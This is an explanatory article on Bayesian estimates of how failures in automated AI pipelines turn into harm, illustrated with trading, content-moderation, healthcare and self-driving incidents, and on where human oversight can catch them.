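# Bayesian models of failure propagation in automated AI systems and the choice of human oversight

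## How does one failure in an automated process become harm?

Banks, hospitals, carmakers and online platforms increasingly let AI systems act on their own outputs. A system approves a loan, adjusts a dose, brakes a car or removes a post, and a person reviews the case later or not at all. Many wrong outputs do no damage, because a check catches them or because nothing depends on them. Bayesian models of failure propagation estimate how often wrong outputs cause harm. They express what people know about a system as probabilities and use Bayes' rule to update those probabilities as new cases come in. The estimates can inform how much human review a system should get and at which points.

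### One loan application

A lender might process loan applications automatically with four programs. The first reads the applicant's payslip and records her income, the second calculates a risk score from her income and credit history, the third approves or declines the loan, and the fourth pays out the money if the loan is approved. This is a *pipeline*, a sequence of stages, each working on the output of the one before.

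Suppose the first program misreads a monthly income of $3,200 as $32,000. This is a *failure*, meaning a wrong output at some stage, whether or not it causes damage. *Harm* is damage to people, property or rights that results when a person or machine acts on an output. Here the applicant gets a loan she cannot repay, which harms both her and the lender. A *barrier* is any check, automatic or human, that can stop the failure before it causes harm. A rule that compares the payslip with last year's tax return is a barrier, and so is a loan officer who reads the file. If either catches the extra zero, the failure is a near miss.

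Engineers who study dependable systems use narrower terms. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish a fault (a candidate cause), an error (a deviation in the system's state) and a failure (a breach of what the service should deliver). By these definitions, the misread payslip is only an error until the wrong loan goes out. The broader sense of "failure" is enough for asking how often a wrong output ends in harm.

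The *automation level* is how far a system decides and acts without a person. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, score it from 0 to 1 on three counts: who decides (0 if a person does, 0.5 if a person approves, 1 if the system does), how hard it is for a person to override the system, and how long it takes to notice failures. The overall score is the highest of the three, on the reasoning that one weak spot is enough to let a failure through. So a lender whose officers approve every loan, but who would take a year to notice a bad one, still scores close to 1. The score ranks arrangements and should not be read as a percentage.

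The *propagation probability*, written P(H | F, A), is the probability that a failure F leads to harm H at automation level A. Srivastava and Sah illustrate it with a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month and gets 3% of them wrong, or 30 a month. At an automation level of 0.9, they suppose that 85% of these failures cause harm, an average of 25.5 harmful cases a month. At a level of 0.1, they suppose that reviewers catch 85% of the failures, which reduces the average to 4.5, although the AI's error rate is the same. They chose these figures to show the arithmetic, so the example is not evidence of how many failures reviewers catch in practice.

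### Where a person can step in

A person can approve each action before the system takes it, watch the system as it runs and be able to stop it, or audit its decisions afterwards. These forms of oversight differ mainly in how much has already happened by the time the person looks.

With approval, the loan officer signs before the money is sent. The officer is then a *gate*, a barrier that an output must pass before the next stage uses it. The main advantage of approval is that it can prevent harm in the individual case, but every application has to wait for a signature. How well approval works also depends on how carefully the officer checks, and people tend to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong (automation bias). *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a working ten-stage pipeline of this kind, which drafts reviews of medical evidence and stops at five points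 for a mandatory human decision.

With monitoring, payments go out while an officer watches for odd patterns and can stop the payments. Some bad loans will probably go out before anyone sees a pattern. How many depends on how long the officer takes to notice and how quickly the payments stop after that.

An audit comes later still. Staff check a sample of last month's loans against the documents. It is too late to prevent errors in those loans, but staff may be able to correct them. They can also find the program that is misreading documents before it affects another month's loans, and measure its error rate, which any estimate of risk needs.

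Lenders can combine all three. In practice, the spacing of human checks varies. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems, and Wang and colleagues report that 68% of the systems in that study ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### How a failure spreads

Much of the recent evidence on how failures spread comes from AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and recorded how the original mistake in each run carried through to the end. Their counts are rough because a language model labeled the runs, no human checked the labels, and one run can appear in several categories.

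Repeated exposure, which was recorded in 38 runs, is the simplest route to harm. Each additional step is another chance to go wrong, so a long process fails more often than a short one even if every step is equally hard.

The reuse of a contaminated result was far more common, at 74 runs. The inflated income stays in the applicant's file. It is used to calculate her risk score, then her credit limit, and next spring the marketing department uses it to offer her a credit card. Each of these later stages works as designed. In the larger of the two collections that Wang and colleagues drew on, the mistake typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run and surfaced only after another two thirds of the run. Evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the failure in 68 of the 95 runs, and agents acted on it in seven.

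Contaminated results are hard to spot because they look like good ones. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal-assistant system in daily use and found that its language model sometimes turned an error into fluent, plausible text and delivered it to the user. Although the system had 4,286 automatic tests, people looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, and the tests kept passing during most of the incidents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they deliberately damaged messages between agents. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Among the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal, rising to 76.2% where the fault had removed part of a message's content.

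One error can also cause several others. Wang and colleagues found this kind of cascade in 23 runs. The inflated income might lead one program to approve the loan, another to raise the limit and another to waive the guarantor. Correcting the income afterwards does not undo these decisions, so somebody has to find and fix each one.

A *common cause* is one fault or condition that makes several stages or barriers fail together. Suppose the lender's tax-return check relies on the same scanning software as the payslip reader. If the software adds a zero to the figures from both documents, they agree and the application passes, so the lender's two barriers work more like one. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, agents in a flat arrangement still completed 53.0% of tasks under faults, compared with 3.3% for agents in a sequence, mainly because the flat arrangement could leave another path for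 the evidence. When the same fault reached every path, attempts to recover the evidence failed.

Speed makes this worse. Srivastava and Sah point to dosing systems that give a wrong medication before clinicians get an alert, and to power-grid controls that cut supply before operators can override them. If a lender's staff take three hours to notice a fault, the lender has 60 loans to unwind when it pays out 20 an hour, and 6,000 when it pays out 2,000 an hour.

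### The compounding sum

A short calculation often stands in for all these routes. Take ten stages, each right 95% of the time. Of 1,000 applications, 950 leave the first stage correct. Of those, 95% survive the second, which is about 903, then 857 after the third, and so on down to 599 after the tenth:

0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 (ten times) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Lin and Yeh say that each of the ten stages in their pipeline would have to be right about 99.5% of the time for the whole pipeline to be right 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues note that with a 99% success rate per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses task length instead of the number of stages and proposes a constant failure rate per unit of length, though its author calls the evidence "merely suggestive".

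The 60% figure assumes that failures at different stages are independent and that nothing corrects a failure once it has happened. It depends heavily on the first assumption. If the same 50 illegible applications cause every stage to fail, 950 of the 1,000 are processed without error, but if each of the ten stages fails on a different 50, only 500 are. Every stage is 95% reliable in both cases, so the true figure can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and 60% is nearer the bottom of that range.

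There is some evidence that multiplying the success rates of single tasks underestimates how often a whole chain succeeds. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. This method predicted that 41.4% of the longest chains would succeed, but 74.4% did, after the researchers excluded groups of tasks with chains that no model could pass. The authors, who work for the software company Postman, offer two reasons. A model that succeeds in the early part of a chain tends to succeed in the later part, so failures cluster. The grading also skipped some intermediate steps, so some failures could have gone uncounted. The authors do not say how much of the gap each reason explains, so the result is evidence against assuming that failures are independent, but it does not establish what to assume instead.

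Correction matters at least as much. If a reviewer after each stage finds and repairs four failures in five, the effective reliability of a stage rises from 95% to 99%, and about 904 of the 1,000 applications come through. Lin and Yeh think the 60% figure substantially overstates the problem, partly for this reason, though they have no validation data for their pipeline. In a small model by Wang and colleagues, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. About one run in ten survives 100 steps with no recovery, compared with about six in ten if a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of recovering.

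But the calculation can also be too optimistic, because the 95% accuracy at each stage may not stay constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models the easy task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in the main test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, where a steady 99% per turn would have left it at 86%. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell further. Models that write out their reasoning before answering largely avoided this second effect, so it applies mostly to systems that answer directly. Still, a lender who tests each stage on clean inputs and multiplies the results may overestimate the accuracy of the whole process.

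*The Horizon Gap*, a survey of agents on long tasks, describes independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right. It also warns that runs tend to either go well or derail badly rather than decline more gently, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will happen. The 401 applications counted as lost in the calculation each contain at least one failure, but the propagation probability determines how many of them end in harm.

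### Bayes' theorem and rare errors

The propagation probability is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another. Reversing the order can change the probability. Nearly every harmful loan may trace back to a failure, even though only a few failures lead to a harmful loan. Bayes' theorem converts one conditional probability into the other, and people who skip this step can be badly wrong when errors are rare.

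Suppose the lender makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. An automatic checker flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. If it flags a decision, how likely is that decision to be wrong?

Many people would say about 90%. Count the cases instead. The checker flags 90 of the 100 wrong decisions. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 right ones, which is 495. That makes 585 flags, and 90 of them are deserved: 2 in 13, or about 15%. An officer who works through the flags will find nothing wrong in 11 files out of 13. Written out, the theorem is

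P(wrong | flag) = P(flag | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(flag) = 0.90 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

The 1% is the *prior*, the probability of an error before the evidence, and the 15% is the *posterior*, the probability after it. An error is about fifteen times as likely after the flag as before, but the decision is still probably right because the base rate of errors is so low. If 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, the same checker would raise 900 correct flags and 450 false ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

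A posterior can serve as the prior for the next piece of evidence, and a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables, extends such calculations across many stages. If a second checker with the same error rates reviews the 585 flagged files, it flags 81 of the 90 wrong decisions and about 25 of the 495 right ones, so a file with two flags is wrong about three times in four. This result holds only if the two checkers make errors independently. If both read the same bad scan, the second flag may add almost no information.

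## How have failures spread in finance and content moderation?

Regulators have reconstructed two trading failures almost minute by minute, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, and recorded what each barrier did. At Knight a technician missed a server, and at Citigroup a trader typed a number into the wrong box, so neither failure began with a machine-learning model. In both cases automated systems acted on the mistake faster than people could work out what was wrong. The evidence on content moderation is much thinner, and most of it comes from the platforms or from users who complained.

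### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, took each customer order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the original. In late July Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation. The missed server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the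 counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was full, and had not retested the function. An order with the switch on would therefore work normally on seven servers but set off endless buying or selling on the eighth.

The first warnings were 97 automatic e-mails that Knight's systems sent to a group of staff from about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before trading opened. The e-mails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC thinks that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the loss. That is plausible, but the SEC does not say how many such e-mails staff got on a normal morning. If they got dozens every day, 97 would have been weak evidence that anything was wrong.

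After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning.

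Most of Knight's checks came before the router, where the orders were still correct, and very few came after it. A price limit did not apply to orders that had arrived before the open, which included all 212. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. Senior staff saw the account filling up at the open, but their screen did not show the limits, gave no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

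Knight then spread the fault while trying to fix it. With orders still going out, it removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers as well. The SEC does not say when this happened or how much of the loss followed it, so it is unclear how much an immediate shutdown would have saved. Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident. In an earlier incident, in October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send out wrong orders.

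Knight announced the often-quoted figure of $440 million the day after the 2012 loss (The Global Treasurer, *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch*, 2012). In its October results, the firm put the total at $461.1 million, made up of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees (Knight Capital Group, 2012). The SEC's figure of "over $460 million" fits the October total, although the SEC attributes all of it to the unwanted positions. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had broken the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

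### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

On a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one box for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box and created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. The main sources are two 2024 documents titled *Final Notice*, one from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and one from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is responsible for the soundness of large financial firms.

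The trader checked the value on the screen, but the price feed used to calculate it was down. The screen used −1 in place of the real price of $7,684.40 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the right number. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five came from hard limits, which traders could not override, and the rest from soft limits, which they could. The warning about the total size of the basket was at the bottom of the list and showed no figure, again because of missing market data. The missing data was therefore a common cause that weakened two checks. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling. A final pop-up then showed that the remaining orders totaled about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

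This resembles automation bias, but the regulators fault the design of the first pop-up, and a warning that traders can dismiss unread is a weak barrier whoever is at the desk. The automatic controls did more, as the FCA's figures show:

| Point in the process | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits at order entry | 58 | $248bn | $196bn |
| Trader's confirmations | 0 | $0 | $196bn |
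| Entry to the trading system | 7 | $7bn | $189bn |
| Suspensions during trading | 242 | $163bn | $24.6bn |

(Subtraction gives $26 billion for the last figure. The difference equals the $1.4 billion that Citigroup had actually sold, which may explain it, though the FCA does not say so.)

These controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but that figure is not a general detection rate. The hard limits applied to each company's shares separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so they stopped the largest orders and let smaller ones through. The seven orders that failed on entry failed because of missing data and exchanges closed for the holiday, not because of their size. One of the controls that suspended orders during trading acted only after a share price had moved 15%. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% in the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.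 The FCA says that the old threshold would have reduced the sales, but does not say by how much.

A hard limit on the basket's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none.

The slow pace of the selling probably helped most. Citigroup's trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads an order over the day, so after 14 minutes it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. That was still 24 times as much as the trader intended to sell.

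Two teams were responsible for watching for trouble. One was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, eight minutes before the order went in. The covering desk received 284 alerts within six seconds and did not act on them. As European share prices fell, its staff phoned other desks and checked the newswires to find out why. The other team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly, and needed several attempts to cancel the order. The second team sent an e-mail about the problem at 9:31, some 20 minutes after the order was canceled.

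Citigroup lost $48 million, and the regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators say the fall "coincided" with the orders, which leaves open how much of it the orders caused.

### How platforms check posts

A moderation pipeline usually starts with *matching*. When a user uploads an image, the platform compares its digital fingerprint with those of material that moderators have already banned. If there is no match, a *classifier*, a model trained on earlier decisions, scores how likely the post is to break a rule. Depending on the match or the score, the platform may leave the post up, remove it automatically or queue it for a human reviewer. If the user appeals, a person or another program reviews the decision.

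The order of these steps varies, and so does the point at which a human reviews the post. A reviewer who sees it before the platform acts can block a mistaken action, but one who sees only appeals steps in after the harm, and only when the user objects.

A platform can also fail in two ways, by removing harmless content or by leaving up dangerous content. A stricter threshold generally reduces one error but increases the other.

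When a platform automatically matches posts against a database of banned images, a single human mistake can lead to many removals. Someone added a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man to Meta's database, and Meta's system then removed it whenever users posted it. The Verge Today reports that 215 people appealed and 98% won. Reviewers reversed those removals one at a time, but Meta left the cartoon in the database until the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, took up the case.

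### YouTube in 2020

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) provides a rare, though old, comparison of moderation before and after the pandemic sent human reviewers home. Normally, YouTube's classifiers send suspicious videos to reviewers, who clear millions of them each quarter, and each cleared video is a near miss. When the reviewers went home, YouTube could either remove less or let the classifiers remove more on their own. It chose the second, knowing that it would take down more videos that broke no rules. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

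YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, according to International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* (2020). MyJoyOnline gives six million for the previous quarter. YouTube says removals "more than" doubled, but by these counts the increase was slightly smaller. The Verge Today reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to more than 325,000, and reinstatements from just over 41,000 to more than 160,000. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore rose from 25% to 50%.

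The 50% is the probability that YouTube agreed a removal was wrong, given that someone appealed it. It doesn't show that half of the automatic removals were wrong, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and those whose videos broke no rule had more reason to appeal. Reinstatements rose from about 0.7% to 1.4% of all removals. These figures understate the error rate if many people with innocent videos never appealed, and nobody outside YouTube can tell how many didn't. Some of the reinstatements may also belong to appeals from the earlier quarter.

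YouTube also reduced the harm from each error. It generally did not issue strikes, which are penalties against a creator's account, without human review unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It added staff to handle appeals and later brought back human moderators.

### Discord and Meta in 2026

The best-documented recent failure is at Discord, a messaging platform. Discord compares uploaded images with a database of known harmful material, and a human moderator normally reviews a match before the company suspends an account. According to LEVEL UP's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* (2026), a bug caused the system to skip this review and lock accounts based on a match alone. The bug had been active since May, and Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, put the number of wrongful bans at around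 8,200 in early July.

The matching system may have been as accurate as before. If moderators had been catching its false matches all along, those errors would have reached users once the bug removed the moderators. Srivastava and Sah's lender example follows the same pattern.

Users noticed that many banned accounts had posted images with grids, such as chessboards, spreadsheets and screens from the game Minecraft. Discord has not disclosed which images set off the false matches, so the grid explanation remains a guess. The company said it had reversed all the wrongful bans and "should have caught this sooner", but some users reported that they still could not get into their accounts. The figure of 8,200 is not enough to work out how much protection the human check had given. That would also require the number of matches that moderators reviewed before the bug and the share they rejected.

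In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reported complaints that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only through more AI. If the AI that handles appeals tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that deletes accounts, an appeal may repeat the error.

The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments for its *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), many from people who said that Meta had disabled their accounts automatically and that no human had handled their appeal. Some said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. The comments are users' own reports, and people with a grievance are more likely to write in, so they are evidence that people experience the problem but not of how common it is. YouTube's reversal rate from 2020 doesn't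 measure how common the problem is at Meta either, because it comes from a different company during an emergency.

The case the Board was deciding involved the opposite error. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not act until she complained to employees she knew. The Board agreed that Meta was right to ban the account but criticized the delay, which had left her exposed to the threats.

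### Minutes and weeks

Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, on average, and the firm lost roughly $10 million a minute. A person cannot review individual orders at that speed, and the most useful thing anyone at Knight could have done was disconnect the router. YouTube removed about 125,000 videos a day in the spring of 2020, which was also too many for a depleted staff to review, but each removal was a separate case that could have waited in a queue. Waiting can also do harm if the video is dangerous.

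The two fields also differ in how far people can undo the harm. Knight and Citigroup could not reverse their trades and had to close the resulting positions at market prices. A platform can restore a video or an account in moments, but this does not make up for the weeks the user spent without it. Several people who wrote to the Oversight Board described losing income and contact with friends. A threat that stays online may cause harm that removing it later cannot undo.

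For estimating risk, the most important difference between the two fields is who notices a failure. A trading firm loses its own money when it makes a mistake and sees the loss in its accounts within hours, even if staff don't at first know the cause. A platform that wrongly bans someone loses very little, and the banned user is the one who notices. At Discord, the error lasted between five and nine weeks. A count of trading losses is therefore likely to include most of the large ones, but a count of successful appeals omits everyone who gave up or never appealed. A model that uses successful appeals as its count of wrongful removals will underestimate the chance of harm, and its estimate can fall simply because appealing has become harder.

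| Case | First failure | Barrier that failed or was absent | Who noticed, and time to stop | Harm | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Technician missed one of eight servers | Second check of the installation; automatic stop after the router | Staff saw positions growing at the open; about 45 minutes | $461.1m | How much the attempted repair added |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Trader used the wrong box | Hard limit on the whole basket; live monitoring | The trader; about 14 minutes after selling began | $48m | How much of the market fall the orders caused |
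| YouTube, 2020 | Classifiers flagged innocent videos | Human review before removal | Creators, by appealing; a temporary policy | More than 160,000 videos reinstated in one quarter | Wrongful removals without an appeal |
| Discord, 2026 | False matches with banned images | Human review, which a bug skipped | Users; five to nine weeks | About 8,200 wrongful bans | Cause of the false matches; how many moderators used to catch |

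## How have failures spread in healthcare and transport?

If a hospital's software ranks a patient too low, she will probably never find out, because the only sign is that nobody calls her. A YouTube creator can at least see that a wrongly removed video is gone. In transport, people notice most failures quickly but may have only seconds to respond.

### A risk score built on cost

Many US health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Health systems used this prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed. Sicker patients tend to cost more, but the US spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because Black patients have less access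 to care.

Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly and has large bills, while the other struggles to get appointments and has small ones. A program that scores patients by their predicted bills will give the second woman a lower score, even if its predictions are perfect, and she may miss out on extra help.

Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

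The failure came at the start, when someone chose what the software should predict. Every later stage could then work as designed, and a developer who compared predicted costs with actual costs might have found nothing wrong. Later data may not reveal the problem either, because a patient who goes without extra care may continue to cost little, which makes her low score look right.

When a clinician makes the final decision, a risk model has to estimate how often she will notice that a sick patient has a low score, and that estimate should probably be low. If the software shows her only the patients with high scores, she never sees the others. Even if she sees everyone, one sick patient with a low score looks like an isolated mistake. The researchers found the pattern by comparing large groups of patients, which a clinician working through individual files cannot easily do.

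### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if staff treat it early. Epic, which makes electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The model is a barrier against cases that staff might miss. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

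Sepsis occurred in 7% of these patients' 38,455 hospital stays, or roughly 2,700. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

The researchers also measured how well the model ranked patients, using the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scoring would give 0.5. The model achieved 0.63, whereas Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

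Epic disputed the study, and differences in method may explain part of the gap. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, and the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The Michigan approach seems better for a risk model, because a warning that arrives after treatment has started cannot prevent much harm.

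As with the lender's checker, a low base rate makes false alarms hard to avoid. If the model catches a third of the sepsis cases and wrongly flags an illustrative 10% of the other stays, about four alerts in five are false. Staff who get used to false alerts may take longer to respond to a real one.

A hospital that counts this alarm as a barrier assumes that staff will respond to alerts and keep looking for sepsis in patients without one. The second assumption matters more here because the model missed so many cases. Staff may have recognized many of those cases without the model, so the patients did not necessarily go untreated. But if staff start to take the absence of an alert as reassurance, the alarm could reduce the number of cases they find on their own.

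### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX 8, crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews how Boeing had assessed the danger of the automatic system involved. The review relied partly on preliminary accident reports.

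The system, MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it meeting the air at too steep an angle. A high reading from either of the aircraft's two sensors could trigger it. Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it completely, they had to use a separate pair of cutout switches.

Boeing classed unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognize the problem easily and correct it immediately. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed this assumption, and Boeing used it for all its models. A hazard's class determines the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training, so an optimistic assumption about pilots could lead to weaker requirements for the aircraft.

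Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots responded when MCAS pushed the nose down, but the simulator moved the tail surface directly and did not simulate a faulty sensor. In flight, the faulty sensor was a common cause of several problems. It made MCAS push the nose down, and it also set off a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, which the pilots had to interpret. The tests therefore measured how pilots responded to the nose-down movement without these other alarms.

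Three crews faced both. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before it crashed. They noticed the automatic movement and turned the system off with the cutout switches. When they turned it back on, the problem returned, so they switched it off again and landed safely. Afterwards the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light, but the NTSB's account does not mention him reporting the automatic movement. After this near miss, the next crew took off in the same aircraft with the same problem.

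On that flight MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, though not fully towards the end. In November the FAA instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still pointing down and they had to keep pulling on the control column. Data from the last 32 seconds suggest that the switches were back on before MCAS acted once more.

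One recovery in three flights is not a usable success rate, because investigators examined these flights because of the crashes. But it is evidence against assuming that almost every crew will respond correctly. The NTSB also noted that a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. Boeing needed such an estimate for its assessment and used an assumption instead.

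### Cruise, October 2, 2023

A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the car had correctly tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the woman then fell out of view of the car's laser sensor, and the software classified a frontal impact as a side collision. The car therefore tried to pull over to the curb when it should have made an emergency stop. It was already in the lane beside the curb, but the software had its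 position wrong. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and Fox Business says the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked her.

Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car in traffic is dangerous too. Here the rule led to a harmful action because one output, the type of collision, was wrong.

Cruise had people watching its fleet from a control room in Arizona. By the time a three-second video reached their screens, the car had misclassified the crash and begun to pull over, Fortune (2024) reported. At 7.7 miles per hour, the speed Exponent gave, a car covers 20 feet in under two seconds, so even an agent who understood the video instantly could have done very little. Investigators could not establish exactly what the agents saw. In a risk model, though, how observant they were would matter little, because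 the car did not wait for them before moving.

Regulators learned the full story late. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. In their first meetings with regulators, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but did not mention it aloud. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

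Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging. This conclusion deserves some caution, because Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients and it interviewed no regulators. Whatever Cruise intended, an outside body that reviews accidents can respond only to what it learns about them. Koopman (2024), a specialist in self-driving car safety who reviewed the case, notes that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut its workforce by 24%.

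### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waiting for a person caused a different problem for Waymo's cars on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The checks had worked in smaller outages, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

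At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. In a filing to the utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but appears to confuse stops with cars. Waymo said that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. However, stopped Waymo cars caused some of that traffic.

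The remote agents' workload shows why a shared cause is so damaging. In a later post on remote assistance, Waymo (2026) said that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each car normally sends one request an hour and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer it, the fleet needs 25 agents. If 800 cars in a blackout each send ten requests an hour while the rest still send one, the fleet needs 85 agents, 15 more than are on duty, and the queue grows. Waymo has not published these request rates or answer times, and its staffing in December may have been different. Cars could still block the road even if the agents answered as accurately as usual.

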